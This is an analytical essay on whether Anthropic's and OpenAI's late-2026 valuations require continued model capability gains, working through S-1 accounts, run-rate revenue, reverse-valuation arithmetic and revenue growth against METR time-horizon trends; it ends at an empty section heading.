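# Whether AI labs' valuations depend on continued capability improvement, and what follows for how they serve models and buy hardware

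## How AI labs earn and spend money, and what investors pay for them

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability available. The best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so investors can't buy shares in it alone. In late 2026, investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at more than a trillion dollars each. Neither earned anything close to what such a valuation would normally require. Anthropic had made an operating profit in only one quarter, and OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue.

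Investors who pay such prices are betting on future profits, which could come from several sources. One is capability improvement, since new models may do tasks that earlier ones could not, and customers may pay for them. More people and firms could also start using existing models. And a lab that keeps a lead over cheaper rivals can go on charging more than they do, however capable its models are in absolute terms. How much of the price depends on each source also matters for labs' own decisions, because a lab that expects rapid improvement has reason to choose different chips, computing contracts and models to serve from a lab that expects a plateau.

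### What the labs sell

Developers and companies mostly pay by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Labs charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which the customer sends. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, lists a price per million input tokens of $2 for Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic sells for faster and cheaper work, and $10 for Fable 5.1, which it sells for long and demanding projects. Output tokens cost five times as much on both. A coding job in which the model reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 therefore costs $6 on Sonnet and $30 on Fable, before discounts. Jobs of that size are ordinary when a model works as an agent, reading files, running tests and checking its own output over many steps, so a customer's bill can grow substantially without any new users.

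The labs also sell subscriptions. Individuals pay Anthropic $20 a month for the basic plan and $100 or $200 for plans with higher limits. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage fees, or 79% of its revenue, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. OpenAI has a much larger consumer business, with more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users by August 2026. It has begun testing advertisements on its free and cheapest tiers.

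Usage-based revenue can disappear quickly. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, and that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The revenue is also fairly concentrated, with five customers supplying about a quarter of it in the first nine months of the year. A lab's sales figures are therefore good evidence of demand this quarter but weaker evidence of demand over the next few years, on which most of its valuation depends.

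### Serving present models and developing the next

Computing capacity, or compute, is the largest cost. Labs rent most of it from cloud companies and use it for serving and development. Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer users' requests, and its cost rises with use. Development means the experiments and training runs that produce the next model, and a lab pays for these before that model earns anything.

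Accountants record the cost of serving paying customers separately from the cost of developing models. The cost of serving them goes into "cost of revenue", and gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting that cost. Subtracting development spending, salaries, marketing and other operating expenses as well gives the operating result. A lab can therefore have a high gross margin and still make an operating loss.

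Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies must file before selling shares to the public. Kahn reported from the filing that Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. That gives a gross margin of 85%, the figure Palazzolo also reports in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

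Two other numbers in Kahn's article do not fit with these: $9.7 billion for "computing and infrastructure costs" in research and development, and the more than two dollars of revenue that the company says it makes for each dollar it spends on computing. Adding $9.7 billion to $2.4 billion gives $12.1 billion, and revenue of $16.28 billion is only $1.35 for each dollar of that total.

According to Sacra's summary of the amended filing of November 2, Anthropic spent $18.808 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, including $9.863 billion in the third quarter. That leaves $8.945 billion for the first half, for all purposes. The $9.7 billion is larger than that total, so it cannot be computing alone. It is most likely the whole research and development expense, including researchers' pay, though that is an inference. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026)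 shows that the ratio of two dollars of revenue per dollar of computing costs applies only to the second quarter, when Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of computing costs, a ratio of 2.08. The ratio was about 1.82 over the whole first half and 1.72 in the third quarter.

A rough split for the first half follows:

- total compute and infrastructure: about $8.9 billion
- serving paying customers: at most $2.4 billion, or 27%
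- everything else: at least $6.5 billion, or 73%

The $2.4 billion is an upper limit because cost of revenue may include things other than computing. The remainder is presumably mostly development, but it may also include the cost of answering free users and of the staff's own use of Claude. The split can therefore only be estimated roughly, at about a quarter for serving and up to three quarters for development. Even so, Anthropic's existing models were earning several times what they cost to run, and developing better ones took most of the computing budget. If Anthropic could stop that development and keep its customers, it would immediately be extremely profitable. Whether it could keep them depends on competitors and demand, which the accounts don't cover.

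### Operating results and the $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025. In 2026 it was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The operating loss for the first half was $693 million, which implies a first-quarter loss of about $1.7 billion.

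Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-notice compute made up half of the quarter's computing bill and is harder to treat as a one-off, because Anthropic will keep paying such prices if it keeps underestimating demand. The alternative is to reserve capacity years ahead, which Anthropic has also done, signing commitments of about $895 billion.

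Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly five times its revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, traced $72.4 billion of the loss to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Anthropic records these notes at their current value. When its shares become more valuable, the notes do too, and the company must record the increase in what it owes as a loss. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, which raised the value of the notes.

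That charge involved no cash, and Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the word "loss" in quotation marks and adds that the notes are in effect already converted into shares. That seems right about the business, but the charge does reflect a real transfer from other shareholders to the noteholders, who receive shares for less than they are now worth. The charge has no bearing on whether selling tokens is profitable. The operating loss of $693 million is a better guide to that, and the remaining loss of roughly $7.7 billion consists of other items outside operations.

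OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts, so its figures come from press reports. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026), OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Adjusted results leave out certain costs, typically the shares a company gives its staff. Anthropic made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion in the same quarter, a margin of 15%. The two companies may adjust their results differently, but no plausible difference in method would account for the whole gap of more than $13 billion.

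### Run-rate revenue, and OpenAI's missing $20 billion

Fast-growing companies prefer to describe their sales by run rate, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives only $68 billion, because sales were still rising during and after the quarter. Anthropic booked about $35 billion over the twelve months to September. All three figures are accurate, but the highest assumes that revenue will stay at the level of one good month for a full year.

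The labs also count revenue differently. Suppose a customer buys $100 of model use through a cloud company's marketplace, and the cloud company keeps $20. A lab can record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, or it can record $80 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way. Anthropic uses the first method. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's first-half sales came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

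This explains a confusing change in OpenAI's reported figures. In September 2026 news outlets widely reported that its run rate had reached $70 billion. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), that someone had adjusted the figure upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Without the adjustment it was about $50 billion, so the lower figure did not mean that OpenAI had lost business. More notably, the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI maintains that it is "rapidly growing".

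### What investors have paid

A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. In a private funding round, a small group of investors negotiates the price of new shares with the company, and that price stands until the next round. The new shares often come with protections that ordinary shareholders lack. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, the price changes as its shares trade. In both cases, the valuation of the whole company is based on what investors pay for a small part of it.

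Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. In the preceding weeks, press reports had suggested a valuation of $1.5 to $2 trillion, but shares in AI companies fell sharply and Anthropic sought a lower price, between $70 and $78 a share. Strong demand raised the final price to $83 for each of 980 million shares, which raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The shares closed the first day just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They later reached an intraday high of $123.18 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*) and traded at around $120 on December 3.

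The company's value at that price depends on the share count, and published counts differ. About 13.2 billion shares existed after the offering. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* evidently used that number when it showed a market value of $1.27 trillion at $96 a share. A "fully diluted" value also counts shares that do not exist yet but that employees and others have rights to. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) describes the $1.5 trillion as fully diluted, which implies about 18 billion shares. At that count, the original range of $70 to $78 a share valued the company at $1.26 to $1.4 trillion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) added up the options and stock units listed in the filing and reached only 15.9 billion, so the larger count must include other rights to shares.

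At $120 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion on existing shares and about $2.2 trillion fully diluted. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gave the fully diluted figure, which is more relevant to a buyer who wants to know what claim on future profits a share carries. It somewhat overstates the value, though, because option holders must pay to exercise their options.

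OpenAI postponed its share offering and returned to private investors. It first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. After AI shares fell, it settled for $1.25 trillion. It had received about $11 billion by November 6 and expected further instalments to bring the total to as much as $20 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI had raised $15 billion at the same valuation by November 12.

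| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Value | About $2.2 trillion fully diluted, $1.6 trillion on existing shares (December 3, 2026) | $1.25 trillion (private round, November 2026) |
| Run-rate revenue | $80 billion, partner sales in full (end of October) | About $50 billion (end of November); $70 billion with partner sales in full (September) |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
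| Operating result, third quarter | Loss of $0.6 billion; adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion | Adjusted loss of $10.9 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments | $131.9 billion (September 30), before the $81 billion share offering | No published accounts; at least $15 billion raised in November |

Investors often compare companies by their sales multiple, which is a company's value divided by a year's revenue. The measure is crude, and they use it when profits are too small or too erratic to divide by. OpenAI's multiple is 25 on the figures that appear most often in the press, a value of $1.25 trillion and revenue of $50 billion. Anthropic's is 20 on existing shares and an $80 billion run rate, which makes OpenAI look more expensive. Counting partner sales in full for both companies reverses the order, because OpenAI's multiple drops to about 18 while Anthropic's stays at 20 (or 27 on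 the fully diluted value). Dividing instead by the $35 billion that Anthropic booked over twelve months gives it a multiple of 45 on existing shares and 62 fully diluted.

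## What today's valuations require of future revenue and profit

A sales multiple of 20 or 25 is a sign that investors expect a company to grow. How much growth they need depends on how much of future revenue becomes profit, what return they want, and what later buyers will pay for the shares.

### From sales to earnings

Shares are claims on profit, so interpreting a sales multiple requires assuming a profit margin. In late May 2026, the leading labs were worth roughly 20 to 35 times their run-rate revenue, with Anthropic near the bottom of that range and OpenAI near the top. In *Moat or Mirage?*, written for the investment firm Research Affiliates, Brightman (2026) assumed that a third of revenue would become profit after tax, and called this assumption extremely generous. At that margin, the labs were valued at 61 to 106 times earnings. At a 10% margin, the same valuations would be 200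 to 350 times earnings.

For comparison, Fortune (2026) reported that the average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, traded at about 34 times its past year's earnings and 25 times its expected earnings for the next year. On Brightman's margin, the labs still traded far above that in early December, with Anthropic at 61 times earnings on existing shares and 83 times fully diluted, and OpenAI at 76 times.

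Better margins alone could not close the gap. A lab worth 20 times its sales would have to keep 59% of its revenue as profit after tax to reach the Nasdaq average price-to-earnings ratio of 34 without any growth. The cloud divisions of Amazon and Google, which Brightman uses for comparison, have operating margins of around 30% before tax. The research firm PitchBook (2026) similarly wrote in June that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation "prices a specific path, not a margin threshold".

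### A worked example

An ordinary valuation starts with a forecast of profits and works out what they are worth today. A reverse valuation starts with today's price and works out what the company must earn to justify it. In its simplest form it is one line:

required revenue = V × (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (P × m)

Here V is the value today, r the yearly return investors want, n the number of years, P the price-to-earnings ratio after n years, and m the share of revenue that becomes profit after tax.

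A valuation of $1.3 trillion, for example, is near the low end of what Anthropic first sought in its share offering and slightly above OpenAI's latest private valuation.

1. Investors want 12% a year for ten years. That multiplies their money by 3.106, so the company must eventually be worth about $4.04 trillion.
2. If buyers then pay 25 times earnings, it must earn about $161.5 billion a year.
3. If a quarter of revenue becomes profit, it must sell about $646 billion a year.
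4. From Anthropic's run rate of $80 billion, revenue has to grow about eightfold, or 23% a year for ten years.

The profit would be between Apple's over the past year ($136 billion) and Nvidia's ($184 billion). The revenue would be more than twice what the whole industry now earns from AI products. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, puts that industry total at $250 to $300 billion, according to 中财网's *AI双雄高估值明年将接受市场现实检验* (2026). The revenue would also be only 2% of the market that Anthropic has described to investors, but that market is $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's yearly output. The small share is limited reassurance, because such figures are what a company could sell if it captured every dollar of its market (Fortune, 2026).

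The 12% return seems reasonable, even though US government bonds pay about 5%. *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026) reports that funds linked to the investment firm Blackstone planned to lend $9 billion for Anthropic's chips at a yield above 10%. Lenders are paid before shareholders, so shareholders have reason to want a higher return than the lenders.

The final multiple of 25 is less cautious than it seems because it assumes growth after 2036. A buyer who pays $25 for each dollar of next year's earnings gets 4% a year if the company pays out all its profit, so the rest of a 12% return would have to come from that growth. If buyers in 2036 expected little growth and paid only 15 times earnings, the company would need about $1.08 trillion of revenue instead of $646 billion, and its revenue would have to grow 30% a year to reach that level.

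The margin matters as much as growth. If it is 10% instead of 25%, the company needs about $1.6 trillion of revenue to earn the same profit, which means growing about 35% a year. If revenue does reach $646 billion but the margin is only 10%, the company earns $65 billion and is worth $1.6 trillion at 25 times earnings. Investors would then have made about 2% a year over the decade, even though they were right that revenue would grow very fast.

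Neither lab has shown that it can sustain even the lower margin. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* put Anthropic's projected second-quarter operating margin at about 5%. The actual margin was about 8%, but the company made an operating loss in the third quarter.

The same calculation for the latest prices of both companies gives the following.

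| Value today | Run-rate revenue today | Margin in year ten | Profit needed | Revenue needed | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 trillion (example) | $80 billion | 25% | $162 billion | $646 billion | 23% |
| $1.3 trillion (example) | $80 billion | 10% | $162 billion | $1.6 trillion | 35% |
| $2.2 trillion (Anthropic, fully diluted) | $80 billion | 25% | $273 billion | $1.1 trillion | 30% |
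| $2.2 trillion (Anthropic, fully diluted) | $80 billion | 10% | $273 billion | $2.7 trillion | 42% |
| $1.25 trillion (OpenAI) | $50 billion | 25% | $155 billion | $621 billion | 29% |
| $1.25 trillion (OpenAI) | $50 billion | 10% | $155 billion | $1.6 trillion | 41% |

OpenAI's rows look slightly worse than they should because OpenAI leaves its cloud partners' share out of revenue. It should therefore report less revenue than Anthropic would for the same business, and a higher margin.

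### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes today's shareholders will still own the whole company in ten years, but labs pay staff partly in shares and sell new shares to raise money. If the number of shares grows by 2% a year and the new shares add nothing to the company's value, the company must be worth 22% more at the end for existing shares to earn the 12% return. In the $1.3 trillion example, this raises required revenue to about $790 billion and required growth to 26% a year. Selling shares for cash raises these requirements less if the company invests the cash well.

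Losses along the way also raise the requirement, because the investors who fund them will want a return too. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, according to 中财网. At 12% a year, investors who supply that amount now will want about $140 billion in ten years. That is only 3 or 4% of the final value in the example, so one such year changes little, but five would matter a good deal. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) makes the related argument that Anthropic's future spending commitments are a large part of why $2 trillion is hard to justify.

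Other omissions make the requirement look too high. Anthropic has a large cash reserve, which a buyer of its shares also acquires, and a profitable lab could pay dividends before the ten years end.

### Why New Constructs arrives at $3.6 trillion of revenue

The stock research firm New Constructs published a much harsher calculation on October 6, when Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion. In *Anthropic Is The Most Ridiculous IPO of 2026* (2026), the firm says that to justify this price, Anthropic would need 1.4 times the combined yearly revenue of the seven largest AI companies and twice Nvidia's profit. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, gives the report's dollar figures as $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035 and $358 billion of operating profit after tax.

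New Constructs starts from Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion and assumes it grows by 1,000% in 2026, to about $51 billion, and by 100% in 2027, to about $101 billion. It then assumes growth of 56% a year from 2028 to 2035, which multiplies revenue by 35. That last stretch is the extreme part of the path. The first two years are not especially demanding, since Anthropic booked $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and $101 billion is only about a quarter above its October run rate.

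Under the worked example's assumptions, a company worth $2 trillion would need about $890 billion of revenue after nine years. New Constructs' figure is four times as high, mostly because it assumes a 10% margin from the start until 2035. That is generous at first, since Anthropic's operating margin in 2025 was minus 175%, but pessimistic later, since it means the company would have no higher a margin on trillions of dollars in sales than on $51 billion. A 10% margin requires 2.5 times as much revenue as a 25% margin.

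The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from how New Constructs values Anthropic in 2035. At 12% a year, $2 trillion grows to about $5.5 trillion in nine years, which is 15.5 times the $358 billion profit rather than 25 times. New Constructs may be assuming little growth after 2035. It may also be deducting the $518 billion of contractual commitments that its report counts as liabilities. If so, it is probably counting the same computing costs twice, because profit is what remains after paying for computing.

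Its lowest scenario is also hard to follow. Anthropic earns a profit of $89 billion in 2035, about what Meta made over the past year, but its shares are worth only $144 billion today. Even after growing at 12% a year until 2035, that value would be less than five times that year's profit. The margin takes ten years to climb to 20%, so heavy early losses could explain part of the low value, and the commitments could explain the rest. A middle scenario, with growth of 36% a year, gives a value of $1.1 trillion.

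New Constructs defends its assumption of a 10% margin by arguing that labs have no pricing power, and it cites an index of token prices that fell from $2.04 in late May to $0.96 in early October. Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half between the second and third quarters, while those prices were falling, but its margin could stay low if rivals keep cutting prices. The 10% assumption is therefore pessimistic but defensible. The $3.6 trillion figure also assumes a low final valuation, so it is better read as what a $2 trillion price requires under those two assumptions than as a general requirement.

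### Damodaran's trillion-dollar forecast

Damodaran published a full valuation of Anthropic in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), two days after the company's filing became public. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) gives the main numbers. Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the fully diluted value at which it sold its shares three weeks later. He forecast that revenue would approach $1 trillion by 2036, growing about 29% a year from the October run rate, with an operating margin of 27.5%. He assumed that each dollar invested would add three dollars of yearly sales, so the expansion would cost roughly $300 billion.

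The discount rate is 9.74%, lower than the yield Blackstone's funds reportedly wanted on their loan. Other parts of the forecast are more cautious. If tax takes a quarter of the operating profit, about $206 billion is left in 2036. The $1.48 trillion value then implies a final price of about 18 times earnings, well below 25. At a 12% discount rate, the same company in 2036 would be worth only about $1.2 trillion today.

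Damodaran is confident in the margin partly because Anthropic's spending on computing fell from more than 250% of revenue to 48% over the quarters in the prospectus. That share rose to 58% in the third quarter, according to figures Anthropic filed after Damodaran wrote.

Damodaran's forecasts for Anthropic's 2036 revenue range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. If value scales with revenue, with the margin and discount rate unchanged, the company is worth about $300 billion today in the worst case and about $2.2 trillion in the best. Buyers on December 3 valued it at about $2.2 trillion on a fully diluted basis. By this rough measure, the market price had risen from Damodaran's central case to the best one within two weeks of the listing.

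Damodaran had become more critical by December. In 中财网's summary of his remarks, he calls Anthropic's current valuation absurd and expects it to fall unless the costs of training and running models drop significantly. He adds that ending up at $1 trillion would still not be a failure for a company that grew from nothing in a few years.

### How much depends on the next two years

The 23% annual growth rate is an average, and nobody involved in the share offering expected growth to be steady. Wang of Reuters reported that Anthropic's offering valuation depended on a forecast of $190 to $200 billion of revenue in 2028. Bankers multiplied that forecast by a sales multiple, a method that The Next Web's *Anthropic’s near-$2tn IPO rests on a revenue forecast for 2028* calls rare in public markets. A value of $2 trillion is about 10 times the 2028 forecast but 25 times the October run rate. The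 article compares Anthropic with the software company Palantir, valued at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue. Comparing that with Anthropic's multiple of 2028 revenue makes Anthropic look cheaper than it is.

On the steady path in the worked example, Anthropic would have about $113 billion of revenue in 2028. The bankers forecast more than that. If their forecast is right, revenue would need to grow only about 15% a year after 2028 to reach $646 billion by late 2036.

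Recent forecasts have been too low. The investment firm Coatue, which co-led Anthropic's February funding round, had projected $200 billion of revenue for 2031, according to the newsletter Newcomer. The bankers expected about that much in 2028. Coatue's projection also shows how much a valuation can depend on the final multiple. Coatue projected that Anthropic would be worth $1.995 trillion in 2030, or 41 times its expected 2031 profit of $48 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. At 25 times that profit, the company would be worth $1.2 trillion.

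*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates the return over ten years to a buyer who invests in Anthropic at a $2 trillion valuation. It assumes that after the first year, Anthropic's revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade from a similar size. If first-year revenue is $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4 to 13.9% a year. If it is $82 billion, a figure based on extending the third quarter's slowdown, the buyer earns 2.2 to 4.5% a year, less than a government bond would pay. The lower case now looks too pessimistic, since Anthropic's run rate had already reached $80 billion by the end of October. But the example shows that a single year's revenue can determine whether a ten-year investment is good or bad.

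### The same revenue from different sources

Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, objects to such models, arguing that their inputs matter far more than the mathematics and that nobody can know what the AI industry will look like in five years. He also suggests that the difference between a valuation of $1 trillion and one of $1.5 trillion probably results from assuming permanent growth of 3.5% rather than 3%. That is an exaggeration, because at Damodaran's discount rate the change would raise the final value by only about 8%. The broader objection is sound, though, because Damodaran's best case for revenue is 7.5 times the worst, and refining the method would not narrow that range.

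The objection is weaker against a reverse valuation, which shows only what a buyer at today's price has to believe and makes no forecast of its own. But that belief can take many forms. *Evaluating Expansion Assumptions in Modern Frontier AI Company Valuation*, from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, says valuations increasingly depend on "expansion assumptions that are difficult to quantify and constrain". Expansion could mean more customers, more work from each customer, or higher prices. Braesemann (2026), in *What does Anthropic’s breathtaking valuation mean for the AI market?*, a comment from the Oxford Internet Institute, treats the share price as a clue to the future of the AI industry. The price is better evidence of how much money investors expect the industry to make than of how the industry will make it.

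The formula doesn't include model capability. Revenue could grow eightfold because eight times as many firms use models like today's, or because the same firms give more capable models eight times as much paid work. Both give $646 billion, so a buyer who wants 12% a year has no reason to prefer either, though the two are very different for a lab deciding what to build.

An analyst using the formula can also choose growth and margin separately, but a lab may have to trade one for the other. 吕 quotes Xie Siyuan, managing director of the investment firm 沂景资本, as saying that the leading companies would quickly become profitable if all labs stopped expanding and scaling up their models. Anthropic's accounts support this, since it spent about 40% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 on computing for purposes other than serving paying customers. Without that spending, it could easily reach a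 25% margin at present prices, but its revenue would then have to grow eightfold with its existing models.

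## Whether revenue growth needs better models or only wider use of existing ones

Different kinds of AI progress affect a lab's value in different ways, so it is too vague to say, as many people do, that anyone who invests at today's valuations is betting on progress. They assume that revenue could not grow eightfold with existing models, and it is far from obvious that it could.

### Three meanings of progress

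Progress can mean greater capability, which enlarges the market because customers can use models for more kinds of paid work. It can also mean a lead over rivals, which doesn't enlarge the market but lets a lab win more of it and charge more, so it mainly affects the profit margin. A third meaning is doing the same tasks at lower cost, which raises the margin if the lab keeps its prices and encourages more use if it cuts them.

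Lowering customers' costs does not necessarily raise a lab's revenue. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who runs the same number of tasks then pays about 40% less, and would have to run about 1.7 times as many for Anthropic to earn the same revenue from them as before.

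When revenue rises after a model release, it is hard to tell what customers are paying for, because a new model can be more capable, cheaper per task and ahead of its rivals all at once.

### The argument that prices assume greater capability

The argument has four steps:

1. Today's prices require years of fast growth, about 23 to 30% a year for a decade if a quarter of revenue becomes profit.
2. Present models can do only some of the work that customers would pay for.
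3. The rest of that work opens up only as models improve.
4. So today's prices assume that models will improve.

The limits of present models don't quite show that revenue growth needs better ones. If present models could do only a tenth of all paid work, but customers now used them for a hundredth of it, revenue could still grow for years through wider use. Better models would be necessary only if the work that present models can do is worth too little to supply the revenue that the labs' valuations require.

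At their latest valuations, Anthropic would need about $1.1 trillion in annual revenue in ten years and OpenAI about $620 billion, or $1.7 trillion together. Businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software, according to the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, whom Fried cites. Even if the two labs took all of that spending, they would fall short. Much of the money would have to come from what companies now spend on staff and outside services, or from consumers and advertisers.

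Companies spend much more on staff than on software. In *Anthropic's IPO*, Lorica (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of more than $40 trillion for the value that knowledge workers generate each year, but warns that this is not the same as revenue available to labs. If customers paid a lab a fifth of what its models' work was worth, $1.7 trillion of revenue would require $8.6 trillion of work, or about a fifth of everything knowledge workers produce. Nobody has measured whether present models could do that much.

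Changes other than better models can also open up more work. According to Rijo, Anthropic's filing lists several reasons a business might hold back from using Claude: it sometimes gives wrong answers with confidence, usage limits change, and Anthropic retires old models that customers have built their workflows on. Better models would help with the wrong answers, but more computing capacity would help with the limits, and fewer new releases would help with the retirements.

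### Longer tasks and faster revenue growth

If revenue depends on capability, the two should rise together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, proposed a now common measure of capability called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time, measured on a set of mostly software tasks.

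In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. An early 2026 analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, had found the same rate and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, but no slowdown had appeared by November.

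Anthropic's run rate grew about as fast, from $1 billion in late 2024 to $80 billion in October 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. But any two quantities that grow this quickly will look related, so shorter periods are more informative. The figures up to May 2026 come from PitchBook and the October figure from Sacra.

| Period | Anthropic's run rate | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
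| Late 2024 to end of 2025 | $1 billion to $9 billion | About 4 months |
| End of 2025 to late May 2026 | $9 billion to $47 billion | About 2 months |
| Late May to end of October 2026 | $47 billion to $80 billion | About 6.5 months |

Revenue growth therefore slowed sharply over a summer and autumn in which models kept improving. The two could still be connected. Time horizons are measured at a 50% success rate, and most customers need a higher rate before they hand over a whole job. Revenue may jump when models become reliable enough for one large kind of work, such as coding, then grow more slowly once most customers for that work have signed up.

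If so, further growth depends on models becoming reliable at other work, and time horizons are weaker evidence of whether they will. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer, and cautions that other tasks may not have seen the same speedup. Lorica adds that demand may behave differently. Companies may build more software when it becomes cheaper, but an insurer that processes claims faster does not get more claims.

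Lorica also reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Customers have reason to switch to a newer model at a similar price even if the old one was good enough, so the figure doesn't measure how much less they would have spent without the new models.

### Anthropic's slower summer and OpenAI's flat autumn

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan 2026). Earlier press reports put the third-quarter figure at 45%. Growth slowed partly because the revenue base was larger. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, but even adding $6.8 billion again would have produced only 59% growth. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by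 about $600 million, which accounts for 5 of the 12 percentage points between 59% and 47%. About 7 points remain unexplained, or far more if one expected revenue to keep doubling.

Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on a period of weak "relative practical model quality". Users disliked Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions problems with data retention on Fable and claims that customers use less in summer.

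If he is right about quality, the quarter is much stronger evidence that a lead matters than that absolute progress does. The best models on the market improved over the summer, which gave Anthropic's customers a more attractive alternative even though its own models had not got worse. Sacra describes this as normal, since companies often use both labs and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. Anthropic seems to see the danger in the same way. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, its core plan is to use AI to speed up AI development, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

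Even relative model quality had only a modest effect on revenue growth. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's sales grew 50% between the second and third quarters. Anthropic grew almost as fast in what was supposedly a bad quarter for it, when OpenAI was thought to be beating it.

Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was $50 billion, 20% lower than the company had hoped, which suggests a target of about $62 billion. The Journal's sources blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and said that customers had not increased their spending. Anthropic's run rate was still rising in October, so demand for AI in general had not stopped growing.

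OpenAI's experience in the autumn is a better test of wider use than Anthropic's in the summer. OpenAI's models were no less capable than in September, and its more than a billion weekly users could have used them for more tasks. Yet its revenue didn't rise, which counts against the view that wider use can drive fast growth without an attractive new model.

The evidence is limited. Two months is a short time, and some of the missing growth may have gone to Anthropic. OpenAI also says that its advertising business is "scaling rapidly", and advertising can grow without new model abilities. More importantly, in both episodes one lab disappointed while its rivals kept improving, so neither shows what customers would do if every lab stopped improving its models and nobody had a better one to switch to.

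### Comparing the labs with large technology companies

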